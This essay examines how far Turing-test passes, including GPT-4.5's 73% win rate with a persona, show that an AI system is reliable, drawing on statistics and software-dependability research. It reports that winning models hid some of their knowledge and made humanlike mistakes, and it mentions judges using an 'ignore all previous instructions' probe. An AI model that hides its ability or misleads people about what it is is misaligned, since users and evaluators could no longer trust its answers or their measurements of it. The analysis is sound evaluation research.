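# Passing one interview and being reliable in large-scale use: what a Turing test can show about an AI system

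## What does a Turing test sample?

The Turing test, proposed by the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, checks whether a machine can pass for a person in a typed conversation. A human judge exchanges messages with unseen partners, at least one of them a machine, and then has to say which is which. For about seventy years no program passed a serious version of the test, but large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of human writing, now have. Similar models also answer medical questions, write software and deal with customers for millions of people. Anyone who depends on them for such work wants to know whether they will do it properly, again and again, when nobody is checking. That reliability may differ from what the test measures, though the two sound similar.

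A Turing test samples a small amount of a system's behaviour, from which people draw conclusions about much more of it.

### Turing's game and his forecast

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a game for three people. An interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and sends both typed questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator about who is who, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. In the usual modern version, a machine and a person of either sex each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

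"As often as before" is a frequency, which no single conversation can settle. Turing knew this, and mentioned that one could use a number of interrogators and compile statistics. His forecast was also a frequency. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning, which means the machine would fool the interrogator at least three times in ten.

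Turing offered that figure as a prediction, though people sometimes treat it as the pass mark. He wanted to know whether any imaginable digital computer could do well at the game. One such machine would be enough for his purpose, regardless of how consistently it performed at anything else.

### Five minutes, then fifteen

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) reported the pass in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which they circulated as a preprint in 2025 and published in a journal in May 2026. Each judge chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine at the same time, and after at most five minutes had to pick the human. Each conversation between a judge and a candidate is an interview, so every game contained one interview of the machine and one of the person.

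The judges were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 participants from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as judge and four as the human candidate. That gave 1,023 games, with a median length of 8 messages and 4.2 minutes. The software capped messages at 300 characters, so a typical conversation held at most 2,400 characters, about a page of text.

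A judge who cannot tell the machine from the human will pick the machine half the time, so 50% is the mark to reach. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, judges picked it as the human in 185 of 254 games, or 73%. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which had the same instructions, in 56% of its games. Jones and Bergen also entered ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could spot a weak machine. They usually could, and picked ELIZA as the human in only 23% of its games.

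Five minutes is short, and the researchers later ran a version in which every game lasted fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games, or 59%, with a median of 22 messages per game, so a model still passed when the games were three times as long. The two GPT results cannot be compared directly because the models differ, but LLaMa played the same persona at both lengths. Among Prolific workers, it won 65% of 139 five-minute games and 56% of 151 fifteen-minute games, which is still a pass. The extra ten minutes may have helped the judges a little, but with so few games the drop could also be chance. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or several hours might be more demanding.

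Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party experiments that had the opposite result. Both used older language models, and judges picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. One of the two, with GPT-4-Turbo as the machine, deliberately followed Turing's own instructions closely, and its judges made almost no mistakes. But the experiments differ from Jones and Bergen's in model and prompt as well as procedure, so we can't tell how much the strict procedure helped the judges. There is some reason to think the model and prompt matter a lot, since GPT-4o, another older model, won only 21% of its games in Jones and Bergen's own experiment when it had no persona to play.

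### Whose result is it?

GPT-4.5's success depended heavily on the persona. Without it, the model won only 36% of its games, even though its prompt still announced the Turing test, explained the game and supplied recent news. That was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges, but it would have satisfied Turing's forecast, since judges were right only 64% of the time. In UC San Diego's account of the research, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen remarks that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

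The 73% applies to a configuration, meaning a model together with the prompt, tools and settings it runs with. The same model could run in one configuration as a bank's help assistant, with access to account records and instructions to be brief, and in another as a homework tutor, with instructions to give only hints. A customer who gets good service from the bank's assistant learns little about the tutor. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 in two configurations, and only one passed. It used a persona they had picked after trying several prompts.

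A run is one complete attempt by one configuration of the system at a task or conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem, dislikes it, and asks again in a new chat has had two runs, and probably two different poems. The 254 games were 254 runs of one configuration. Judges caught the machine in 69 of them, which is compatible with a pass because the test only requires the machine to succeed about as often as its human rivals.

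The choice of judges matters too. In the five-minute games, LLaMa with its persona won 65% of the time with Prolific workers as judges but only 45% with undergraduates, who shared a campus with the human candidates and could ask about it. Most judges asked fairly easy questions. In 61% of games they made small talk about the candidate's day or job, and in half they asked about feelings, opinions or humour. They tested knowledge and reasoning in 12%. Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the candidate to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either.

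The imitation game may also reward mistakes. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the sample answer, given after a pause of about thirty seconds, is 105621. The correct total is 105721. An error of 100 would be a fault in bookkeeping software, but in the game it isn't penalized and may even help, because people make such errors. Jones and Bergen found that judges who chose a candidate as human because it didn't know something were right more often than most, so a language model has to hide some of its knowledge to win. In UC San Diego's account, Bergen says the models won because they made the sort of mistakes a human would make.

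### The two-hour version

A much more demanding test has been planned since 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Each trial has three judges and four candidates, made up of one computer and three human "foils" whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Every judge interviews every candidate for two hours by text message, so a trial includes 24 hours of interviews, six of them with the computer.

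The computer must then meet two criteria:

- At least two of the three judges must declare it human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

A computer can meet both criteria despite one bad interview. Suppose two judges call it human and rank it 3, while the third recognizes it as a machine within minutes and ranks it 1. It has fooled two of the three judges. Its median rank is still 3, however badly the third conversation went, and that will normally put it level with or ahead of two foils.

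A session consists of at least three trials. In a three-trial session, the computer gives nine interviews totaling 18 hours. Kurzweil's rules don't specify whether the computer has to pass all three trials or only one, and they leave the detailed procedure to a committee with one member from each side and one neutral member. Even if the computer has to pass all three, judges could identify it in three of its nine interviews and Kurzweil would still win.

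The bet is for $20,000, and neither man has rushed to declare it settled. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil rejected that year's claim that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, though accepting it would have helped his side of the bet, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. More recent forecasts lean Kurzweil's way. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) put the bet up for prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 525 forecasters together gave an 85% chance of a pass before 2030.

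Side by side, the samples look like this. The totals count only the machine's conversations.

| | Five-minute games, GPT-4.5 with persona | Fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 with persona | Wager, session of three trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews of the machine | 254 | 150 | 9 |
| Length of each | up to 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| Total conversation | about 21 hours at most | 37.5 hours | 18 hours |

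The wager and the San Diego experiments involve total conversation times of the same order of magnitude, each less than one person's working week. The wager uses long interviews, so a judge has time to set a hard problem, follow up on the answer and come back to it an hour later. The San Diego experiments use many more, shorter conversations, which give a much better estimate of how often the machine convinces people.

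### What stays outside

Work with consequences is one of the things missing from all of these designs, however many interviews one adds. Turing's rule was that "the interrogator cannot demand practical demonstrations", and under the wager's rules candidates may invent their life histories. A lot of valuable work is text, and in two hours a judge could ask for a contract clause or a piece of code and read it closely. But nobody will sign the contract, so the only consequence of a bad clause is that the machine loses a vote.

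The people in a Turing test also differ from those in deployment, the use of a system by real users on real tasks. A judge knows that the other party may be a machine, and her only aim is to find out. Users have other aims. A passenger whose flight has been cancelled might ask an airline's AI assistant for a seat tonight, typing half a sentence and getting the flight number wrong. She isn't testing the assistant and may well believe whatever it tells her. If it invents a refund policy, she may find out only when the refund fails to arrive.

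Nobody in these tests puts the same request to the machine a hundred times and counts the good answers. The 254 games come closest, but each judge asked different questions and compared the machine with a different person, so the 73% reflects variation among the judges and those people as well as in the machine. Repeating requests would test a large part of what people mean by reliability, which is how consistently a system performs across repeated runs, changed wording and changed conditions, and how bounded its failures are. For example, a reliable assistant that is asked whether two common medicines are safe together gives the right answer every time, even when the question is misspelt. If it doesn't know, it refers the person to a pharmacist instead of guessing. A judge in a Turing test sees the answer once and considers only whether a human might have given it.

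A Turing test also doesn't sample long periods of unsupervised work. Even in a two-hour interview, the judge keeps sending messages, and each one gives the machine a chance to detect and correct a mistake. A system that a small firm leaves to reorganise its customer files over a long weekend gets no messages. If it misinterprets the instructions on Friday evening, it may continue working from that mistake until Tuesday.

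## Why might one conversation be evidence of general ability?

A small sample can be informative. A cook can tell how salty a pot of soup is from one spoonful, if the soup is well stirred. Several philosophers and computer scientists have defended the Turing test on similar grounds, arguing that a machine that can do well in an open conversation must be able to do many other things that the judge never sees it do.

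### The quick probe

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this idea the quick-probe assumption in *Can Machines Think?* (2004), an essay first published in 1985. The assumption is that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. To illustrate it, he invented a test for great cities. A city is great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a French dish of pike dumplings for lunch. They are only signs of greatness, but a city that has all four will almost certainly have good bookshops and theatres too, so the visitor needn't check.

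Conversation suits this kind of checking because ordinary sentences depend on so much knowledge. Dennett took an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." Here "they" means the group. If we replace "advocated" with "feared", "they" means the committee. The grammar is the same, so a machine has to know something about committees and parades to tell who "they" are. A judge can think up questions like this in seconds, on any subject. In their preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen mention that a live judge can also ask more questions wherever the machine seems weak.

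French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, claimed even more for short questions. He thought they could reveal associations that people build up over a lifetime without noticing, such as how well a made-up word would suit a breakfast cereal. He concluded that no computer without human experience of the world could pass a rigorous test. GPT-4.5 passed without such experience, but its judges mostly made small talk, so the San Diego games don't settle whether French was right. Dennett attached a similar condition. According to Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, a mailing-list summary of the essay, Dennett considered the unrestricted test plenty strong "if well used" and complained that weakened versions were everywhere.

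As Dennett pointed out, a small town could cheat by hiring some musicians and athletes, renting a Rembrandt and employing one cook. It would then qualify, but it would still be a small town. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a machine's pass is strong evidence unless somebody built the machine for the test, in which case it is weak evidence. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, believes that Turing meant to exclude machines built for the test altogether. He cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that the machine automatically grew into a form somebody had planned.

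GPT-4.5 is somewhere in between. OpenAI trained it for general use, and similar models do plenty of work besides conversation, so Dennett's assumption has held up fairly well. But Jones and Bergen chose the persona for the test. It roughly doubled the model's win rate without making the model better at software or medicine, so the score must depend on something besides general ability.

### Performance as evidence

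Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, argued that a machine would need more than ordinary human intelligence to pass for a person. It would have to invent a past, and people find a fictional life history harder to defend than their real one. He was answering Kapor, his opponent in the bet, who had argued that people are embodied, emotional and conscious, and that they don't get most of their experience from books. Kurzweil replied that the Turing test is a test of performance. To pass, a machine would have to reflect on itself and respond suitably to emotion, whether or not it was conscious in any deeper sense.

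This is plausible for the wager's two-hour interviews, which give the interviewer time to look for contradictions. In a five-minute game, with about four messages from each side, a machine needs to invent only a detail or two about its life. A machine that could defend its story for two hours would have outdone people at inventing and remembering a life, but that skill may not help it much with a task such as bookkeeping.

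In 1976, the philosopher James Moor made the more modest claim that a pass is "a source of good inductive evidence" that a machine thinks, not proof. We reason this way about people. If a new neighbour gives sensible answers to a few questions in Portuguese, we expect her to understand the next one. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber recounts the debate that followed. Douglas Stalker objected that a computational procedure explained a machine's good answers better than intelligence did. Moor thought that intelligence explained them at least as well. The two explanations may be compatible, since an intelligent computer would presumably be following some procedure too.

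Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, complains that Moor's reading does not explain what intelligence is. That hardly matters to a firm that is choosing a customer-service system and wants to know what it will do. The firm would care more about how strong the evidence is and how many conversations it takes, and Moor's argument gives no figures for either.

### Stored answers

An imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) poses a problem for all of these arguments. Suppose somebody writes down a sensible reply to everything a judge could type, then to everything the judge could type next, and so on for an hour, always answering as Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would. The machine only has to look up the conversation so far and print the stored reply. It would pass every Turing test of up to an hour, yet the only intelligence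 behind its answers would be Aunt Bertha's. Block concluded that good conversation can't by itself establish intelligence, because it also matters how the machine produces its replies.

Shieber agrees that such a machine is conceivable, but he argues that a judge can rule it out, with a tiny chance of error, given some very safe assumptions about physics.

His method comes from theoretical computer science, where an interactive proof is a way to convince somebody of a claim by answering her questions. Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that neither is a redrawing of the other. Victoria can't work this out herself. She secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its dots, shows Peter the result and asks which network it came from. If the networks differ, Peter can always tell, given enough computing power. If they are the same,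 he can only guess, and he will be wrong half the time. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Victoria must pick at random and keep her choice secret, because otherwise Peter could give the right answers without knowing anything about the networks.

A judge's freedom to ask anything plays the same part in a Turing test. Shieber first has to generalize from the conversations that judges held to all the others they might have held. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with one red region of unknown size. Each dart represents a conversation, and the red region contains the conversations in which the machine would answer sensibly. If three out of four darts land on red, the region could easily still cover less than half the board, but if 75 out of 100 do, it almost certainly covers more. In Shieber's main example, a machine has a general capacity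 for sensible conversation if the red region covers at least half the board.

Now suppose that judges hold *k* conversations, and that the machine answers sensibly in more than three-quarters of them. A machine without the general capacity would fail in more than half of conversations on average, so it would need a lot of luck to fail in fewer than a quarter. Shieber uses a standard result about random samples, the Chernoff bound, to show that the probability of such luck is less than *e*^(−*k*/16). The formula gives these limits:

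| Number of conversations | The chance of a false pass is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 20 | 29% |
| 100 | 1 in 500 |
| 300 | 1 in 139 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10^27 |

For 300 conversations, Shieber gives the risk as 1 in 10^10, which doesn't follow from his formula. The error is harmless because the formula overstates the risk, and an exact calculation gives an even smaller figure than his.

A single conversation is very weak evidence of a general capacity in Shieber's sense, because a machine that answers sensibly in just under half of all conversations has nearly an even chance of doing so in any one of them. But one conversation can be excellent evidence that the machine isn't relying on stored answers.

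A machine like Block's needs an entry for every conversation it can handle, and the number of possible conversations grows enormously with their length. Shieber relies on an old estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, which means that every ten additional characters multiply the number of possible conversations by about a thousand. He then estimates how much information the universe could hold, assuming one bit in each of the smallest volumes that quantum theory allows, and rounds the total up to 10^200 bits. A table that covered every conversation of about 670 characters, or 140 words, would not fit. People can say 140 words in less than a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, a table for conversations of about 800 words would not fit.

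If the judge goes just 100 characters past the limit, then on Shieber's figures a table as big as the universe could cover only about one in 10^30 of the possible conversations. A judge who picked one at random would almost certainly pick one that isn't in the table.

Real machines are much smaller than the universe. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed in San Diego, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits, and the same arithmetic gives a limit of 43 characters. An ordinary sentence is longer than that, so LLaMa can't be replying by looking up answers in a complete table.

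In his calculations, Shieber assumes that judges pick their conversations at random from everything anyone could type, which real judges don't. A much smaller table could hold decent replies to ordinary small talk. Shieber notes that an inventive judge might do better than random choice by following up on suspicious answers, but he also warns of the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to subjects she knows the machine can handle. The transcript will look impressive to anyone who doesn't know how she chose her questions. In another of his examples, a six-line program passes two Turing tests at once by forwarding each judge's messages to the other.

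### Having an ability and using it dependably

A pianist who plays a difficult sonata without a mistake has shown that she can play it, but one good performance is little evidence that she will play it that well every night of a six-week tour. A machine can likewise have an ability and still fail on many of the occasions that call for it, and it is reliable only if it succeeds on nearly all of them.

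The arguments for the Turing test mostly support the conclusion that a machine has an ability. Dennett's assumption concerns what a winning machine can do, and a machine that can do indefinitely many things may still do some of them badly half the time. *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett's later commentary on Turing's paper, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which removes any doubt about whether the ball went in. Finding out how often the player scores takes many more shots. Moor's kind of reasoning provides a little more support for dependability, because after a long series of good conversations it is reasonable to expect the next one to go well too, if the judge is similar. Those conversations give us much less reason to expect the machine to prepare a tax return well.

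In Shieber's main example, a machine counts as having the general capacity even if half of its conversations would go wrong, and it passes if it does well in just over three-quarters of the sample. A pharmacist who gave sensible advice to only three in four customers would soon lose her licence. Shieber had a good reason to choose a low standard, since people also say foolish things sometimes and we don't conclude that they can't hold a conversation, but he adds that it could be higher. To show that a machine answers sensibly in at least 99% of conversations, with a pass mark of 99.5% of the sample, we would need 5,000 conversations by his formula to get the same assurance that 100 gave in the main example.

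"Sensible" is also a weak requirement. Shieber takes the word from Block and uses it for whatever a judge would accept as human. A machine that confidently states the wrong dose of a medicine, as a mistaken person might, gives a sensible answer in this sense.

### The comparison with hiring

Employers also rely on short interviews when they hire, and few people think this unreasonable. If half an hour is enough to choose an accountant, then perhaps a conversation of that length can also show whether an AI system is fit to do accounting.

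Psychologists have measured how well job interviews predict performance by comparing candidates' ratings with how well the same people later did the job, usually as judged by their supervisors. The resulting correlation, called the validity of the job interview, is 0 if the ratings have no predictive value and 1 if they predict performance perfectly. Sackett, Zhang, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reanalysed decades of this research. They estimated a validity of 0.42 for structured job interviews, in which the employer asks every candidate the same planned questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale, and 0.19 for unstructured ones. The long-standing estimates had been 0.51 and 0.38. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for the missing data on how rejected candidates would have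 done.

These numbers mean that an employer who hires the higher-rated of two candidates will pick the better worker about 64% of the time with a structured job interview and 56% with an unstructured one, if ratings and performance both follow a bell curve. Choosing at random would give 50%. Structured interviews nevertheless had the highest average validity of all the selection methods that Sackett and colleagues compared. A Turing test is more like an unstructured interview, since judges ask whatever they like and have no scale for scoring the answers.

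Even the modest link between one conversation and general ability depends on facts about people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a clear and thoughtful answer about one subject is some evidence of how a candidate will handle the next. A candidate who can explain how she would calm an angry customer has often had to do it. Employers also assume, without asking, that an accountant who speaks fluently about tax law can tell when a page is missing from a file and will remember on Tuesday what she promised on Monday. Nearly all applicants can do these things, so the interview doesn't have to test for them.

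A machine may have some of these abilities without the others. *The flawed Turing test* cites Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without any other skill of an intelligent being. The post also imagines "super-chatterbots" that talk almost perfectly but produce plans that sound good and then fail. This forecast was too pessimistic, since today's language models can do much more than chatter. But a model could still discuss tax law better than most accountants and overlook the missing page, a combination an employer would hardly ever see in a person.

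Abilities may go together differently in machines than in people. A newer and larger model usually beats an older one at most tasks, so a model that is better at conversation will often be better at keeping accounts as well. But this is only a comparison between models, and it doesn't follow that a model that converses as well as a person will keep accounts as well as a person. The research on job interviews can't show this either, because all of the candidates were human.

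## How much can a few conversations reveal about a failure rate?

If a machine can have some human abilities without the others that usually accompany them in people, we can only learn how often it fails by counting its failures, and a handful of conversations gives a poor estimate. A three-trial session of Kurzweil's wager includes nine conversations with the machine. A machine that goes wrong in one conversation out of ten has a 39% chance of getting through all nine without a mistake.

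A clean record still rules out the highest failure rates, and a short formula shows which ones.

### What a clean record rules out

Let *p* be the chance that a system fails in any one run. If the runs are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all *n* runs succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. To find the highest rate that survives, we set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

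*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a machine gets through nine interviews without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 28%. A machine that failed 20% of the time would still have about a 13% chance of doing this, so we can't rule that rate out.

For larger samples, the limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, when *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for more than 30 cases in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, as a reminder to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

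| Runs, all successful | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 9 (the wager) | 28% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 254 (as many as GPT-4.5's games) | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

If one of the 254 runs had failed, the limit would be 1.9% instead of 1.2%. Even the lower figure would allow almost 12,000 failures in a million conversations. To show that a system fails at most once in a million conversations, we would need about three million conversations without a failure. At five minutes each, they would take 28 years if held back to back.

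*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example of how little a record with no failures can show. Contrast agents are substances that make organs show up better on a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients, and none of them reacts. The upper limit on the new agent's reaction rate is 1.8%, twelve times the known rate for the standard agent, so the new agent could be much more dangerous, but it could also be safer. Even if the two agents were equally dangerous, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients would react.

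### What the observer believed beforehand

The formula leaves out anything we knew before the test. In Bayesian statistics, an observer starts with a prior, which describes how likely she thinks each possible failure rate is, and revises it using the results. One convenient family of priors, the beta distributions, works like a set of imaginary earlier runs. If her prior is equivalent to *a* failures in *m* runs, after *n* runs without a failure she should expect a failure rate of *a*/(*m* + *n*).

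Suppose two firms are thinking of buying the same AI assistant. The first has no idea how good it is, so its prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This is equivalent to one failure in two imaginary runs. The second trusts the developer, and its prior is equivalent to one failure in a thousand imaginary runs.

| Expected failure rate | Before the test | After 9 clean runs | After 254 | After 3,000 |
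|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 50% | 9.1% | 0.39% | 0.033% |
| Second firm | 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.080% | 0.025% |

After nine interviews, the firms' estimates still differ by a factor of about 90. The second firm has learned almost nothing from the interviews, so its low estimate comes almost entirely from its trust in the developer. Bringing the two estimates close together takes thousands of runs.

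The first firm's seemingly neutral prior gives even odds that the assistant fails more often than it succeeds, which hardly anyone would believe about a commercial product. Statisticians have proposed several other priors to represent ignorance, and Winkler and colleagues found that the choice matters a lot when there are no failures. After ten clean runs, the 95% limit can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on the prior.

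In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived a rule of thumb from one such prior. If a program has run for some time without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has an even chance of running that long again without failing. An AI system that got through eighteen hours of interviews without a failure would therefore have an even chance of getting through the next eighteen.

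They also calculated how much a modest test can add to a strong belief. Suppose a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and engineers have tested it for a thousand hours without a failure. In one of their examples, an observer who is convinced after the test that the program meets this requirement must have given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test. The thousand hours raised that to 50%.

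A strong prior can be reasonable if good evidence supports it. For the new contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues built a prior around the old agent's record, and after the 167 patients their 95% limit was 0.11% instead of 1.8%. This prior assumes that the new agent resembles the old one. A firm that judges a new language model by its predecessor's record makes the same assumption, which is harder to defend for software. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

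It is also a mistake to treat an upper limit as an estimate. Nine good interviews put the upper limit on a machine's failure rate at 28%, but that doesn't mean we should expect it to fail 28% of the time. Using the limit to be cautious can even lead people to underestimate a risk. Casey, the newborn daughter of Smith, one of the three statisticians, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, so her chance of having it depended heavily on how often the test raised false alarms. With the rule of three's limit of 3 false alarms in 13,000, that chance was below 2%. With the statisticians' actual estimate of 1 in 14,000, it was about 5%.

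### When the arithmetic applies

All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent. If a tester rewords the same question a hundred times, the runs aren't independent, because a machine that can answer one version can probably answer most of the others. In San Diego, each judge played several rounds and many made the same sort of small talk, so even 254 games without a failure would be somewhat weaker evidence than the table suggests.

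A clean record also applies only to the configuration that was tested. A new model version or a rewritten prompt restarts the count of failure-free conversations, even if the change was a repair. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempt to fix one fault may introduce a worse one, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time.

Finally, the test questions have to resemble what real users ask, in roughly the same proportions, because a failure rate depends on the users as well as the program. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a conventional program is either right or wrong for a given input and internal state, and that chance comes in because the outside world decides which inputs arrive. Language models usually add some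 chance of their own, since they choose their words partly at random. An assistant could make very few mistakes with a bank's customers, who mostly ask about balances and lost cards, and many more with the bank's tax lawyers.

### Why a verdict of "human" doesn't count failures

To calculate a failure rate, someone has to notice the failures, but the judge in a Turing test is trying to tell whether the candidate is human. A mistake may even help the machine pass. Under Kurzweil's rules, candidates don't have to tell the truth about their life histories or "other matters", so a false statement doesn't count against the computer unless it makes a judge suspicious.

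Nobody can therefore calculate GPT-4.5's error rate from its win rate. Somebody could check its answers in the transcripts, but judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the San Diego games. If that share holds for GPT-4.5's games, about 30 of them would be useful. Even if none of those 30 contained an error, the upper limit on the error rate would still be about 10% of games.

### Software that must almost never fail

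Engineers faced the same statistical problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures in civil aircraft to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years from just one of its critical systems.

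Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for reliability of this kind. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure every ten billion hours. An engineer testing a single copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years. One failure is too few to tell such a system dependably from one that fails ten times as often, so they recommended waiting for three, which would take the 10,000 copies an average of 342 years. The rule of three also gives 342 years for a test with no failures.

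The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each repair improves the program less than the one before, and the next fault takes longer to find. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini mention, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. Butler and Finelli projected one program's record of early repairs forward and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

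Neither paper claims that software this reliable can't exist. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the American Bell system's telephone switches, which ran complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew this only because very many switches had been in use for a long time. For a new system, Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as the developers' past successes and mathematical proofs about the program, and concluded that it would help only a little. One alternative is to design the surrounding system so that less depends on the software. Under British guidance for nuclear plants, assessors were never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, a rate that about 30,000 tests without a failure could support.

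In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message but denied having set any fixed numerical limit. Faster and cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible. They argued that as tests grow longer, the remaining doubt shifts to other things, such as whether the testing equipment works properly and whether the means of judging the answers can be trusted.

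Butler and Finelli conceded that even extreme reliability is measurable if a system receives inputs rarely in use and engineers can test it much faster than that. AI assistants are close to this case. Many copies of a language model can hold conversations simultaneously, so a developer could produce three million conversations without waiting 28 years. Most uses also require far less reliability than aircraft do. But somebody has to check the answers. If an expert needs five minutes for each conversation, checking 3,000 takes 250 hours, or about six working weeks, and will support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand. Checking three million would take one expert about 125 working years.

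### The skilled interrogator

Defenders of the Turing test can reasonably reply that a skilled interrogator looks for weaknesses, whereas the formulas assume questions are drawn at random from what users might ask. She may therefore learn more from nine interviews than someone else would from thousands of ordinary conversations.

An interrogator who chooses her questions can find faults that a random sample of the same size would probably miss. Suppose an assistant always mishandles one kind of request that makes up one in a thousand user requests. Nine random requests have less than a 1% chance of including one. If the interrogator suspects the weakness and each of her questions has a one-in-three chance of hitting it, she has a 97% chance of exposing it within nine questions.

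Software engineers distinguish this kind of test from the kind that yields a failure rate. Strigini and Pizza (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, use "operational" for testers who choose test cases according to how probable they are in actual use, and "debug" for testers who often choose cases they think likely to cause a failure. According to Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, debug testing aims to find defects so that programmers can remove them, while operational testing aims to assess how reliable the program already is.

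The interrogator's results can't show how often the assistant will fail in ordinary use, because she doesn't know how often ordinary users ask the sort of thing she asks. Say the assistant fails on three of her nine questions but handles all other kinds of request well. If one in ten ordinary requests is like hers, users will see it fail about 3% of the time. If only one in a million is like hers, they will see it fail about once in three million requests.

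An assistant that untangles a trick question about tax treaties may still copy an account number wrongly, so handling an interviewer's hardest questions doesn't show that it will be safe with easy ones. Engineers can infer that a bridge that holds twice its normal load will hold the normal load. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that this inference requires a measurable stress and behaviour that changes smoothly as the stress increases, and that software usually has neither. They regarded "stress testing" of software as at best a help in debugging.

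When a good interrogator looks for a fault and doesn't find it, that is still some evidence that the system is reliable. Bertolino and Strigini's *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* relates confidence in a program that passes its tests to how readily testing reveals the program's faults. Suppose there is an even chance that an assistant has a certain fault, and the interrogator would catch it nine times out of ten. If she doesn't find it in a single session, the chance that it is there falls to 1 in 11. However, we would need to know how often she catches such faults, perhaps by planting known ones in practice systems and seeing how many she finds. The San Diego judges might not have scored well, since few of them tried the tactics that worked best. The 1 in 11 also applies only to the fault she was looking for. A large language model will almost certainly have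 others, and whether they matter much depends on how often users run into them.

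## How far can the best attempt differ from the typical one?

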